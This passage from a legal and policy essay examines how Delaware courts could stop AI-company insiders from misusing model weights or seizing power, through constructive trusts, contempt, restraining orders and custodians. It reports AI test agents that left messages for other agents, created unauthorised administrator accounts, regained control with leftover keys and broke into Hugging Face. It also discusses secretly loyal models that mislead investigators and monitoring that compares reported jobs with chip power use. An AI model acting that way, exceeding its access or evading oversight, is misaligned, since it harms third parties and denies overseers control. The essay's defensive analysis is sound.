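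Several people can hold the same weights at once, so an order to return them does not by itself deprive the insider of them, as the transfer of Guth's shares deprived him of the stock. The developer usually still has the original and gains nothing from another copy. It needs the insider to stop using the model, name everyone who received it and delete every copy he holds. A constructive trust would help against recipients who knew the weights were stolen, and in recovering any money the insider made from selling them. For the weights themselves, an injunction against using or copying them would be the main remedy.

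### Returning a model to the people who took it

A constructive trust also does little against insiders who misuse a model without taking its weights. If a chief executive reserves the strongest model for himself and runs it on the company's servers, the company still owns and possesses the weights. A judge could order him to stop or to give up what he gained, but he would have no weights to return.

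If the chief executive moved the weights elsewhere, a stockholder could sue on the company's behalf and win a constructive trust, and the judge would then order him to return them to the company. But if he were still chief executive, he could log in the next morning and use them again, because the order would not remove his access.

Courts have faced a version of this problem with money. In *Perlman v. Feldmann* (1955), a federal appeals court found that the head of a steel company had wrongly profited from selling control of it. Paying the profit to the company would have benefited the buyers, who now controlled it, so the court awarded the minority stockholders their share directly. Delaware judges can also order payments to innocent stockholders in unusual derivative cases. But this remedy works only if the recovery can be divided. Giving each innocent stockholder a copy of a dangerous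 model would be far worse than leaving one copy with the company.

The plaintiff would need other orders to take effect at the same time:

- **Removal or suspension of the insiders.** Removing a director for disloyalty usually takes an earlier judgment, so the ruling on the weights might have to come first. An interim order barring the insiders from company systems could cover the gap.
- **A custodian or receiver for the models.** This person would decide who could use them until stockholders elected an independent board, which may never happen if the insiders hold most of the votes.
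- **Control of credentials.** The custodian would need the administrator accounts, encryption keys and cloud logins, and would have to replace them before the insiders learned of the order. Otherwise anyone who had kept an old key could still get in.
- **Control of computing power.** Data centre operators and cloud providers would need to know whose instructions to follow, and to stop any jobs that the custodian had not approved.
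- **An examination of the returned model.** Outside experts would compare it with an earlier version and test it for secret loyalties before anyone used it.

A judge is unlikely to grant all this as part of a constructive trust. After the *Enhabit* trial, the plaintiffs asked for a trustee who could review whether the rival company's decisions were in their interest. Will refused, because a trustee appointed to transfer property needs only enough power to ensure the transfer happens. She gave the trustee access to financial information, advance notice of payments to owners and a veto over affiliate transactions worth more than $100,000. At an AI developer, similar limits would let a trustee check where the weights were but not decide who could run them. To get that power, the plaintiff would have to meet the separate test for a custodian.

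Returning the weights is much safer if independent directors already control the company. For example, directors at Anthropic whom the founders did not choose could receive the weights and lock the founders out.

### A trust over the business built with the model

The remedy is strongest when the insider has used the model to build something a court can find and divide. In *Enhabit*, three senior officers of Encompass, a home healthcare company, secretly worked with the private equity firms Nautic and Vistria to set up a competitor called VitalCaring. They used Encompass's information and business opportunities and recruited its employees. To hide the founder's role, they exchanged documents through chains of lawyers and called her "Voldemort" in messages.

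The plaintiffs first asked for up to $462 million, an estimate of what the private equity firms had expected to gain. But VitalCaring had never made a profit, and its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation had fallen by more than 70% in about eighteen months. Will thought the old forecasts were too unreliable to support damages. She instead imposed a constructive trust on VitalCaring's future profits, so that the defendants would not avoid a remedy just because the trial came before they had made any money.

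She then had to decide how much the plaintiffs should receive. She could have let the investors recover their capital and given the plaintiffs every dollar after that, but the investors would then have had no reason to make VitalCaring grow. Axios' *Judge says two private equity firms enabled "egregious" behavior* (2024) describes the remedy she chose as a custom version of a constructive trust. The investors had put in $330 million, which was 57% of the $581 million she estimated VitalCaring's equity would be worth when they sold it. She let them keep 57% of each payment to VitalCaring's owners and gave the plaintiffs the other 43%.

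The same formula could give an AI developer much more. Suppose a founder secretly takes a developer's model and uses it to start a rival. Investors who knew about it put in $3 billion, and a judge expects the rival to be worth $12 billion. The investors would keep 25% and the developer would receive 75%. A judge might credit the rival for its own research, but a company that grew quickly because it started with a stolen model would be worth far more than its owners had put in. The pension funds that sued over xAI might have similarly sought a share of Musk's stake.

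A developer trying to stop a power grab would do better to receive shares in the rival than a percentage of its profits. If it received most of the rival's voting stock, as Loft did with Pepsi, it could replace the directors. The new directors could then tell staff to hand over or delete the weights and tell cloud providers to shut down the servers. People at the rival would know where to find copies that the developer could not find by itself. A percentage of profits would leave the founder in charge of the model. The order in *Enhabit* gave the plaintiffs 43% of the proceeds of any sale but did not stop the defendants from selling their shares, partly because the plaintiffs had not asked for such a restriction earlier.

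The threat of a trust could also make it harder for the rival to raise money and hire before judgment. Someone who invests in the rival knowing about the suit may not qualify as an innocent buyer, so the developer might be able to claim part of that investor's shares as well. Banks and large investors usually ask about lawsuits before they commit money, and many would rather wait than buy into a dispute over ownership. In *Enhabit*, the trust also covered payments on the shares that VitalCaring had given its managers. Engineers offered shares in a rival would have to consider that a court might later give much of the shares' value to the company they had left.

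But none of this would put much pressure on someone who did not need outside money. An insider with enough computing power could keep his copy private, sell nothing and hire nobody, and the court would have no shares or revenue to take. Suing over a rival company also takes years. The *Enhabit* plaintiffs collected their first large payment, $43.1 million, in early 2026, according to Reuters' *Enhabit and Encompass Health Secure $43.1 Million in Delaware Fiduciary Breach Case*. Most of it was probably for legal fees, since Will had awarded only about $1.6 million in other damages. The payment came more than three years after they sued and more than five years after the founder and the two firms began planning the rival, VitalCaring, which competed with the plaintiffs for most of that time.

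## Enforcing an order against someone who resists

Most people obey the Court of Chancery because they want to keep their jobs, their shares and their freedom to do business. When someone refuses, the other side has to ask the judge to hold that person in contempt. The judge then escalates the penalties, usually starting with fines and turning to jail last. In a dispute over the translation company TransPerfect, the process took eight weeks. In one over ZST Digital Networks, a Delaware holding company with its business in China, it took almost six years to reach arrest warrants.

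### Contempt, fines and jail

The plaintiff starts by filing a sworn statement. Under Chancery Rule 70(b), quoted in Fox Rothschild's *Court awards sanctions and attorneys fees for violation of injunction*, the statement must show that the defendant received or knew of the order and describe how he disobeyed it. The judge then usually orders him to appear and explain himself.

To win, the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the order bound the defendant, that he knew of it and that he violated it. The violation must be more than technical, and the order must have made clear what it forbade (Bouchard 2019, *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*). The plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant meant to disobey, although intent can affect the penalty.

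Civil contempt is meant to make someone comply, so the defendant can end the fine or leave jail by obeying. He is entitled to notice and a hearing, but not to a jury. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, and the defendant gets the protections of a criminal trial. A plaintiff trying to stop an insider who is still using a model would therefore ask for civil contempt.

TransPerfect's co-founder Philip Shawe bought out his partner in 2018, under a court order that required later disputes about the sale to be heard in Chancery. In August 2019 the company sued the court's custodian in Nevada anyway, over about $65,000 in fees. The ZST case began when the company ignored a judgment letting Peter Deutsch, a large stockholder, inspect its records.

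| Step | TransPerfect | ZST |
|---|---|---|
| Contempt motion | August 26, 2019 | January 25, 2013 |
| Finding of contempt | October 17 (day 52) | March 20, 2013 (day 54) |
| Pressure applied | $30,000 a day from October 21 unless the company dropped the Nevada suit | Receiver appointed March 28, 2013 (day 62) |
| Motion to jail the officers | None | January 11, 2018 |
| Outcome | Company said on October 21 (day 56) that it would drop the suit | Arrest warrants on January 7, 2019 |

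TransPerfect kept pursuing its Nevada suit while the contempt motion was pending, expanding its complaint and asking that court for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Bouchard then imposed the fine and said he would consider raising it if the company held out for another ten days. Montgomery (2019), in *TransPerfect Spikes Nevada Suit, Avoids Chancery Sanctions*, reports that the company gave in hours before the fine was due to start. TransPerfect says it dropped the suit voluntarily because it had won access to the custodian's invoices at a hearing that day. A later court filing on Docket Alarm states that the court granted the custodian's contempt motion only in part.

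The fine may well have influenced the company, but a $65,000 claim is easy to give up. Judges must use the least power that will achieve their purpose, and earlier Chancery fines ran from $10,000 to $20,000 a day. Bouchard considered $30,000 a day modest for a company that had attracted bids above $750 million. A proportional fine for a developer worth $1 trillion would be $40 million a day. The company's other stockholders would bear much of the cost of a fine on the company, so a plaintiff should ask the judge to fine the insider personally.

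Delaware judges treat jail as a last resort, and some people will endure it for years. H. Beatty Chadwick, a Pennsylvania lawyer, spent 14 years in jail for civil contempt because he did not hand over $2.5 million in a divorce case. He said he no longer had the money. Jail would at least keep an insider away from the company's systems, but any AI agents he had left running could keep working.

### Having someone else perform the act

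Under Rule 70, a judge can also appoint someone else to do what the defendant refuses to do, at the defendant's expense. The act has the same legal effect as if the defendant had done it. Delaware's Family Court has a similarly worded rule, *Rule 70 Judgment for specific acts; vesting title; contempt*.

A court can most easily carry out an order without the resisting party's help when the order concerns legal paperwork. In a dispute over Stream TV Networks, a judgment required SeeCubic to give Stream its shares in another business. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, Stream then accused SeeCubic of transferring all 1,000 shares to a third company. Morris James' *Imposing a remedy of first impression chancery divests party of stock ownership* explains that in October 2022 the court took ownership of stock away from the party that had disobeyed, which the court called a "remedy of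 first impression." The judge could do this without the owner's help because share ownership is a legal status.

Deleting a copy of model weights takes working credentials and access to the right machine. A judge could appoint an engineer to do it, but the engineer could not delete the copy if the insider had changed the credentials. An AI company could prepare for this by storing emergency administrator keys with an independent trustee and having security staff test them regularly.

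### Who has to obey

Under Chancery Rule 65(d), an injunction against a company also binds staff who know of it and outsiders who knowingly help to break it. In *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks, Inc*, ZST's chairman, Bo Zhong, and his son Lin, the chief financial officer, argued that they couldn't be in contempt because Deutsch had sued only the company. Laster (2018) rejected this, quoting a 1911 U.S. Supreme Court decision holding that people responsible for a company's affairs are guilty of disobedience if they know of an order and "fail to take appropriate action within their power."

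The same principle would apply to a company run largely by AI. A judge could hold a manager in contempt for leaving an AI agent running despite knowing of the order.

| Whose help an insider may need | When an order against the company binds them | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and security staff | When they know of it and act for the company | Refuse to start a job, suspend accounts |
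| Cloud providers | When they know of it and help to break it | Stop a job, lock an account |
| Data-centre operators | When they know of it and help to break it, though one that supplies only space and power has a better defence | Refuse entry, switch off named machines |
| Banks | When they know of it and make a payment it forbids | Hold the payment |

It can be hard to tell when an outside provider is helping someone violate a court order. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that an order to take down defamatory posts did not bind the website that hosted them, because the site had only left them up. In 2015 a federal judge in New York held that an order against the operators of a pirate music site did bind Cloudflare, which had kept helping users reach the site after learning of the order. A cloud provider that kept running a forbidden training job would be more like Cloudflare, since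 the job could not continue without its servers.

A provider could still argue that it was acting independently, and judges aren't allowed to punish independent outsiders who haven't been heard in court. Federal judges have somewhat more power over such outsiders. In 1977 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order making a telephone company help the FBI install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The statute it relied on doesn't apply to state courts such as Chancery.

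A plaintiff can avoid much of this argument by naming the provider as a defendant, if the court has jurisdiction over it, and asking for an order addressed to it. The order should give account numbers and cluster names, because a provider can't be expected to work out which of its customer's jobs serve the chief executive. The court can also appoint someone else to act for the customer. In the ZST case, the judge put an outsider, called a receiver, in charge and gave the receiver control over the company's bank accounts. A bank or cloud provider dealing with such a receiver would only have to follow its customer's instructions.

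A Delaware court's order does not automatically take effect in other states. Delaware's sheriffs have no authority at a data centre in Texas, and a Texas judge does not have to enforce a temporary Delaware order as if it were a final judgment. The plaintiff would need a lawyer ready to file in Texas the same day. The ZST receiver asked a federal court in New York to let him seize records from the company's former chief financial officer, its accountants and its investor relations firm. The court agreed 19 days after his appointment, and he got the documents.

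### Directors and officers who live elsewhere

Few leaders of AI companies live in Delaware. But under section 3114 of the Delaware Code's *Process; Commencement of Actions*, anyone who becomes a director of a Delaware corporation agrees that plaintiffs can serve him through the company's registered agent in the state. As in a section 225 suit, he can't stall the case by avoiding service.

The statute covers only certain officers, including the president, the chief executive, operating, financial, legal and accounting officers, the controller and the treasurer. It also covers the highest-paid executives named in the company's securities filings and anyone who has consented in writing. In August 2026, *Altigen Communications, Inc. v. Day* (Laster, 2026) dismissed a company's suit against its chief strategy officer, who lived in Utah and was not covered. Working for a Delaware corporation from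 another state was not enough to bring him under Delaware's general jurisdiction statute either.

Laster mentioned chief science, technology and information security officers among those the statute does not automatically cover. At an AI developer, these people might know the most about a secret training run, or be in charge of it. The statute also covers someone who does a listed officer's job under another title, but proving that takes time. The simplest solution is for the developer to have every senior technical employee sign the written consent when hired.

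Under Section 366 of the Delaware Code, *Compelling appearance of nonresident defendant*, a judge can order a nonresident to appear, publish the order at least once a week for three weeks, and seize his property, which can include shares in Delaware companies, to make him come. According to the Delaware General Assembly's *Relating to Non-Resident Defendants*, he can ask for the property back once he appears, and the judge must normally release it unless the plaintiff shows that this could make a judgment harder to collect.

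In *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the power of Delaware courts to seize stock. The owner of one Greyhound share had used that power to seize stock belonging to the company's officers and directors. The Court held that owning Delaware stock did not by itself give the state's courts power over the owners in an unrelated dispute. The legislature soon passed section 3114 to give the courts jurisdiction over directors. Seizure is still useful when the plaintiff claims the shares themselves, for example through a constructive trust over a rival company an insider has built. It does not work on shares of a Texas company or on assets held through a foreign one.

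The ZST receiver had more trouble with assets abroad. By July 2013 he had replaced the directors of ZST's subsidiaries in the British Virgin Islands, and a court there had dismissed Bo Zhong's challenge. He also gained formal control of the Hong Kong company above the Chinese business. But the Zhongs still ran the business. They refused to let a potential buyer visit, and the buyer withdrew. When the receiver tried to replace Bo in 2015, Bo moved about $3 million of assets to a company his son controlled, and a Chinese court dismissed the receiver's lawsuit on technical grounds.

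In a similar Nevada case described by Seiden Law, the receiver's own firm, a judge fined the chairman of a Chinese company $500 a day from June 2015. Eight months later the judge ordered his arrest until he handed over the corporate seal. An insider who moved model weights to a country whose courts wouldn't help would be at least as hard to reach.

### Checking orders about AI systems

The wording of an order matters more when the defendant resists. The order appointing the ZST receiver told officers to cooperate, but it did not name the Zhongs or set dates for particular acts. Five years later Laster said he could have sanctioned them anyway, but he first required a new order with specific instructions and gave them 60 days to comply. The receiver renewed the request for arrests in September 2018, according to Law360's *ZST Digital Networks Inc*, and the warrants followed in January, according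 to *Chancery Issues Arrest Warrants For Chinese Tech Execs* (Sullivan, 2019). An order against an executive should set deadlines for specific tasks, as the draft restraining order against misuse does, because an order "not to misuse the model" would invite the same delay.

A judge can appoint a monitor, a neutral person who reports to the court on whether a company is complying with an order, but establishing one can take months. A federal judge in New York appointed a monitor for Apple in October 2013, after finding that the company had conspired to raise e-book prices. Apple objected to his fees and his requests to interview executives, and an appeals court did not clear him to continue until February 2014. He was reviewing antitrust training and policies, which are much easier to inspect than an AI model.

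A monitor at an AI developer would need a small technical team with:

- read-only access to the job scheduler, access logs and stored model versions
- network and power records supplied directly by the data centre or cloud provider
- a protected copy of the logs on machines the company can't change
- permission to question engineers without their managers present.

The team could compare the jobs the company reports with the electricity its chips use. A large mismatch would suggest a hidden training run. If the two matched, the team would still have to test the result of each reported job for secret loyalties.

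The independent machines matter because experts working on a defendant's systems depend on its staff. In November 2024 *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI over copyright, told a court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results the newspaper's experts had stored on a machine OpenAI supplied. The newspaper's lawyers did not think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper's side had requested.

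### Would an order change anyone's behaviour?

Courts have no force of their own and depend on the executive branch to carry out their judgments, as Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist No. 78* in 1788. In 1957 Arkansas's governor used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school that federal judges had ordered to integrate. President Eisenhower sent in the army, and the students attended. An insider who expected the president to do nothing, or who had military or hacking capabilities the government could not match, would have little reason to fear a warrant from a Delaware court.

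An insider usually needs other people's help, and a court order changes the risks of helping. An engineer told to start a training run can ordinarily assume that the chief executive has the authority to ask for it. Once he knows a judge has forbidden the run, he risks contempt himself by starting it, and he can show his manager the order when he refuses. The cloud provider's lawyers would probably rather suspend one account than defend a contempt motion. If the order is public, each of these people can also expect others to refuse, which makes refusing less dangerous. Police officers asked to remove dissenting directors from the building, or military officers about to accept the company's model, would also have a judge's ruling to consider.

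The ZST case supports both arguments. The receiver quickly got records from people in New York, while managers in China resisted him for years. The Zhongs, who often visited the United States, ignored the Delaware case until the receiver asked for their arrest. They then hired a lawyer, who responded on the last day allowed, but they contested the order instead of obeying it.

Orders worked better on people who had something to lose in a place where courts would enforce them. A frontier developer that relies on thousands of employees, rented computing power and American banks depends on many such people, so an order would probably stop most of what its chief executive wanted to do. The sceptics' argument is much stronger if he owns the data centres and AI systems do the engineering. A developer can help keep orders partly effective by requiring people he can't dismiss to approve large training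 runs and transfers of weights, and by writing into its cloud contracts a duty to act on court orders within an hour.

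## Court time set against the speed of a power grab

Even an order that everyone obeys cannot prevent a power grab that insiders have already completed. In the cases described so far, courts took from three days to more than seven years. Times in the table run from the complaint or the request for urgent relief.

| Procedure | Quickest ruling | Slower ruling | What the plaintiff must show |
|---|---|---|---|
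| Temporary restraining order (TRO) | 3 days (CBS, refused); 5 days (xAI's engineer, granted) | 16 days (Paramount, refused) | A plausible claim and imminent harm |
| Status quo order | A few days, if both sides agree on terms | About as long as a disputed TRO | A real dispute over who holds office |
| Preliminary injunction | 17 days (Anthropic) | 133 days (Cloudflare) | A probable win and irreparable harm |
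| Expedited trial | 28 days (*FrontFour*) | 158 days (*Akorn*) | Full proof |
| Derivative suit without urgent relief | 22 months (Tesla and xAI, dismissed) | 7½ years (Tesla pay) | Specific facts against at least half the board, then full proof |

In the quick cases, the plaintiffs already knew what they wanted to stop. The Department of Defense had announced its decision about Anthropic, and xAI could name the engineer it accused of copying files. Someone trying to stop a power grab would first have to discover it, and would then need people at the company to carry out the court's order. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how long that could take.

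### How long OpenAI took to notice its own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to complete a cybersecurity test. The incident shows how quickly a developer noticed misuse of its own systems when it had no reason to hide anything. It was not an insider power grab, because no executive directed the agents and OpenAI did not want them to break in. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives the dates.

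| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in a shared software store | 69 |
| About May 26 | An internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access | 55 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a test and let the test continue | 23 |
| July 5 | A second alert follows an outage; responders find that the agents have administrator control of the store | 15 |
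| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests | 13 |
| July 11 | Agents begin breaking into Hugging Face | 9 |
| July 19 | A third alert starts a new investigation | 1 |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 0 |

OpenAI took nine days to make the link, even with the help of Hugging Face's July 16 announcement of the attack. The earlier signs went back eight weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. OpenAI's monitoring tools had worked, but staff treated the findings as a problem with one test. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the agents' messages or understand why they mattered.

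An executive's misuse could be harder to spot. The agents scanned the network, crashed a server and created unauthorised accounts, whereas an executive could use permissions the company had given him. However, developers have had more reason to watch for unusual activity since July, and a similar alert might now get a quicker response.

In the other incident, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. Nobody was trying to seize power then either, but someone could have completed a two-month plan in that time.

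OpenAI also needed time to stop the models once it had decided to. By July 23 staff had reported shutting down all work that used the model family mainly responsible, and the company had locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more version it had since found. OpenAI controlled its own systems and wanted to stop, but it still needed nine days after the discovery to find everything. A plaintiff should ask for a sworn list of every version of a model, including those trained from it, and expect the first list to be incomplete.

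Cutting off access was also difficult. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On July 19, agents running on a different model had regained administrator control of the software store by using key material that earlier agents had left behind. A judge who orders a company to suspend an executive's accounts should therefore also order it to replace any keys the executive could have copied.

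### How fast an insider could move

The Hugging Face attack is also some of the best evidence of how fast AI agents can attack. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. The court in the CBS case needed two days just to hold a hearing. An executive who told agents to attack a target could also give them internet access, passwords and instructions, which OpenAI's agents had to find or work out for themselves. But taking power would require much more than breaking into one company, and Hugging Face found and announced the intrusion within five days.

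In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. That would be between March and September 2027. A stockholder who began an ordinary derivative suit on the day he published would probably still be arguing over demand futility when that period ended. A plaintiff who got an injunction as quickly as Cloudflare's stockholders did would have it by the end of January 2027.

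Amodei called this forecast a worry, and it concerned agents that had escaped their developer's control. An executive who directed agents would have a clearer aim, but he would also want to keep the internet, the banks and the company working for his own use. The forecast is therefore a better guide to how much damage agents could do than to how soon one person could use them to rule.

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI with political institutions. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The Tesla pay case lasted almost twice as long as those four years.

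Researchers at Forethought, who consider much more capable systems, estimate that an AI could do a month's thinking in a day, and perhaps a year's. At the lower rate, the 17 days that Anthropic waited for its injunction would give an insider's AI the equivalent of 17 months to plan, and Cloudflare's 133 days would give it 11 years. The researchers also think that AI from a single project could contribute more to military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

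Those estimates assume AI that surpasses top human experts, and the researchers acknowledge broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive. Faster thinking also would not speed up building a factory, shipping chips or completing a government purchase by the same proportion, although the researchers expect AI to automate physical work eventually. Until then, a court would have its best opportunity to act at the steps that need deliveries, signatures or other people's agreement.

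### Four plans and the first order that could reach them

The next table applies the five intervals to four possible plans. The court times come from the cases above, and the compliance times draw on OpenAI's shutdown. The detection times for the three hidden plans are assumptions, since no public case provides a figure.

| | Announced change of share structure | Diversion to the insider's own company over six months | Covert takeover in four weeks | Hidden loyalty in a model |
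|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | None | 2 months | 10 days | Months, or never |
| Filing | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 week, if the board sues | 2 days | 2 weeks or more, to test the model |
| Hearing and order | 4 weeks to 5 months | 3 to 16 days | 3 to 5 days | 3 to 16 days |
| Compliance | Same day | 9 days at the developer, longer elsewhere | 9 days | Months |
| First order | Preliminary injunction, or an agreed pause | TRO against further transfers | TRO suspending access | TRO against a scheduled release or training run |
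| In time? | Probably | For whatever has not yet moved | Barely | Only before the model spreads |

Suppose the founders of a listed developer announce a plan to issue new shares that would let them keep a majority of the votes while selling most of their stock. Stockholders could read the terms and closing date and sue in their own names. As at Cloudflare, they would probably need discovery to show that the directors who approved the plan had acted in bad faith. The company might agree to a pause, as Meta did within about four weeks. A temporary restraining order would be necessary only if the founders brought the closing forward.

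This case is easy because the plan needs a public step. At a private developer, founders with enough votes might sign written consents before other stockholders heard about them, as National Amusements did at CBS two days after the complaint. An injunction would stop the founders from making their control permanent, but they would keep whatever control they already had.

**The diversion.** A chief executive gradually sends a developer's weights, engineers and chips to a company he owns. Suppliers, banks and departing staff would each know something, so an honest finance team might uncover this within two months. An independent board could suspend him that day and sue within a week. If a judge took 16 days to issue a TRO and the company took nine more to carry it out, the transfers would stop after about 92 days, roughly halfway through his plan.

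The board would need to tell the judge what had moved, who had approved it and when the next transfer was due. Invoices, delivery records and transfer logs could establish all three. A stockholder suing derivatively could also request a temporary restraining order, but would rarely have these documents and would need a witness from inside one of the companies.

A court order would be weaker if it came after the weights had moved to another company. A judge could still bar that company from using them and later impose a constructive trust on its shares.

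Suppose an executive attempts a covert takeover. He gives himself private, unmonitored use of a developer's strongest model and directs thousands of copies to break into the systems of government agencies and rival companies. He needs four weeks to finish. A security engineer discovers the scheme on the tenth day, the independent directors sue two days later, the judge rules within three to five days, and the company takes nine days to find every copy. The last copy stops between day 24 and day 26. If the engineer's colleagues took 55 days to recognise what they had found, as OpenAI's staff did, the plan would have been complete for more than a month by then.

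The directors should therefore suspend the executive's accounts first and go to court afterwards. A status quo order would still help if he disputed their vote. Breaking into government systems is a crime, and federal prosecutors can seek a warrant without waiting for a corporate lawsuit. For either the order or the warrant, someone would have to name the accounts, machines and models involved, preferably with logs and a sworn statement as support.

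In April 2025, Forethought's researchers thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. The known methods took a lot of technical work and produced basic deception that was easy to discover. While that remains true, several employees would probably have to help or ignore it, and any of them could become a witness. The researchers expect AI to take over more of the development work, including the jobs of the people who might notice.

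A plaintiff would need a scheduled event, such as the model's release, to show that the harm was imminent. The evidence could be a test that revealed the model's loyalty or a record showing who had altered the training data. Forethought recommends that auditors have access to the model's internals, training data and training code, including the code's full change history. On the first day of the case, a judge could order the company to preserve all of these.

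Investigators would have to avoid relying on the model they were investigating, since Forethought warns that secretly loyal systems could give their owner's opponents misleading advice. Lawyers now use AI to sort through large collections of documents, and in a secret loyalty case they should use another company's system. The order should also cover every model that the suspect one had helped to train, since it could have passed the loyalty on. If the developer had not kept an earlier version that it could trust, it might need months to build a replacement.

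### Are courts too slow for AI?

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026) that courts are largely too slow to rein in AI companies. Most of his evidence comes from copyright suits against these companies, and he cites a count of 105 such suits. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. By May 2026 the court had recorded over 1,300 filings and other entries in that case, and the trial judge still seemed far from a decision. In the first months of 2026 the parties were arguing over access to chatbot records and the questioning of an expert. Over the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled, from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

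He thinks this kind of delay influences the result, because judges become less willing to declare a practice unlawful as businesses come to depend on it. He points out that the 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together exceed Argentina's annual output. A ruling that training on copyrighted text is illegal would put much of that money at risk. He therefore expects courts to avoid such a ruling, whatever they might have decided in 2022.

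But he makes an exception for injunctions. He calls the one Anthropic won against the Department of Defense "a fast form of relief", and says the company would have suffered a "sustained wound" if the judge had refused it and the case had gone on at the usual pace. He also says cases need not take so long, because judges already have tools to speed them up. He wants judges to reconsider how much extra evidence is worth the wait.

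The judges in his copyright examples have to settle a new legal question for a whole industry, so they want a full record. In a power grab, by contrast, an executive who secretly trained a model to serve himself would be breaking a duty that Delaware courts have enforced for generations, and the argument would be over what he did.

In a power grab, delay would almost certainly favour the defendant, who would control the AI systems during the case, although Wilf-Townsend says nobody can know in advance who benefits from the slow pace of courts. If a model loyal to the defendant were running in thousands of customers' systems, a judge would hesitate to order it switched off. If the developer had merged with another company in the meantime, the judge would have to consider new stockholders who had done nothing wrong.

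His exception also covers fewer insider cases than it seems to, because Anthropic was challenging a public decision. A plaintiff trying to prove a hidden loyalty would probably be more like Cloudflare's stockholders, who needed private messages and waited 133 days.

### Visible steps and personal risk

The case for relying on courts depends largely on how much an insider must do in the open. Forethought's researchers accept that building a military force is currently slow and visible and requires many people. An insider without an army would need a government to buy his systems, which involves contracts, testing and deliveries. He might also need new data centres, more chips and loyal managers. Most of these steps take months, and each involves someone a judge could restrain.

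The researchers think advanced AI could remove this protection by designing and building weapons without human workers. But an executive would first have to replace most of his company's staff, which would take time, and the people who lost their jobs would know they had been replaced, even if they did not know why. His plan would be most exposed during that period, so a developer's directors should look more closely if its security and safety teams are being replaced.

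Visible steps toward a power grab help only if someone recognizes what they mean. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in May and an alert in June, and both times underestimated how serious the activity was. An executive who limited access to a model, dismissed a safety team or bought chips could give a plausible business reason each time. Stockholders might understand the pattern only after several decisions, and a judge would probably presume that each was honest unless the plaintiff could connect them.

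Courts can also influence a power grab even if they rule too late to stop it. If the attempt failed, an engineer or finance director who helped could lose shares, have to give back profits or face contempt. These risks last for years, so even a slow derivative suit has some deterrent value. The risks matter most to people who doubt that the plan will succeed. The leader may be confident enough to ignore them but still need help from staff who are less sure.

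Forethought's researchers suggest that many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity appeared. If they are right, modest obstacles could prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could get past them. They offer this as a reason for hope but do not measure it. They note that coups often succeed by making success look inevitable. A public hearing held while the outcome was still uncertain would make that impression harder to create.

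Deterrence would weaken as AI systems replaced the people who could be deterred. An executive who needs 5,000 employees to cooperate has to worry about which of them will refuse. If he needed only three, he could choose them carefully and promise each a large reward.

### Measures that would shorten the response

Developers could shorten some of the intervals in advance. A few of the measures below already exist, but none has been tested against an insider power grab.

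| Measure | Interval it would shorten | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives agree in advance to a fast trial and accept that a breach causes irreparable harm | Hearing | Irreparable harm clauses are common in merger agreements; for AI executives, the package is only a suggestion |
| Independent directors with their own lawyers and power to sue | Filing | Boards create such committees for particular deals; a permanent one with power to sue is a suggestion |
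| Embedded evaluators | Detection | Working at Anthropic; promised by OpenAI; proposed as a legal requirement |
| Outside auditor reporting to an independent board committee | Detection and filing | Six companies have agreed to it voluntarily |
| Whistleblower channels | Detection | Partly required in California; researchers propose wider protection |

A contract clause stating that secret use of a model would cause irreparable harm could decide a request for a temporary restraining order (TRO). In the CBS case, the plaintiffs had a plausible claim but were denied a TRO because the judge thought he could undo the harm later. An executive who had signed such a clause would find it harder to argue that the harm could be undone, though a judge could still disagree with the clause.

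A contract could go further and let the head of security and two independent directors, acting together, suspend any executive's access for 14 days. The company would act first, and an executive who objected would have to persuade a judge to restore his access. This would reduce the time to the first restriction from days to hours. Rival directors could abuse this power, so the contract should require a sworn reason for the suspension and end it automatically unless a court extends it.

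An AI developer could prepare to sue as quickly as Twitter did by giving a committee of independent directors permanent authority to sue in the company's name, lawyers already under contract, and a budget the chief executive could not cut.

Insiders might try to abolish the committee, as Conrad Black did at Hollinger. Writing the committee into the company's charter would help, because changing a Delaware charter generally requires approval from both the board and the stockholders. A founder with most of the votes could still replace the directors, though generally not at Anthropic, where a trust elects most of them.

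Amodei proposed in September 2026 that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

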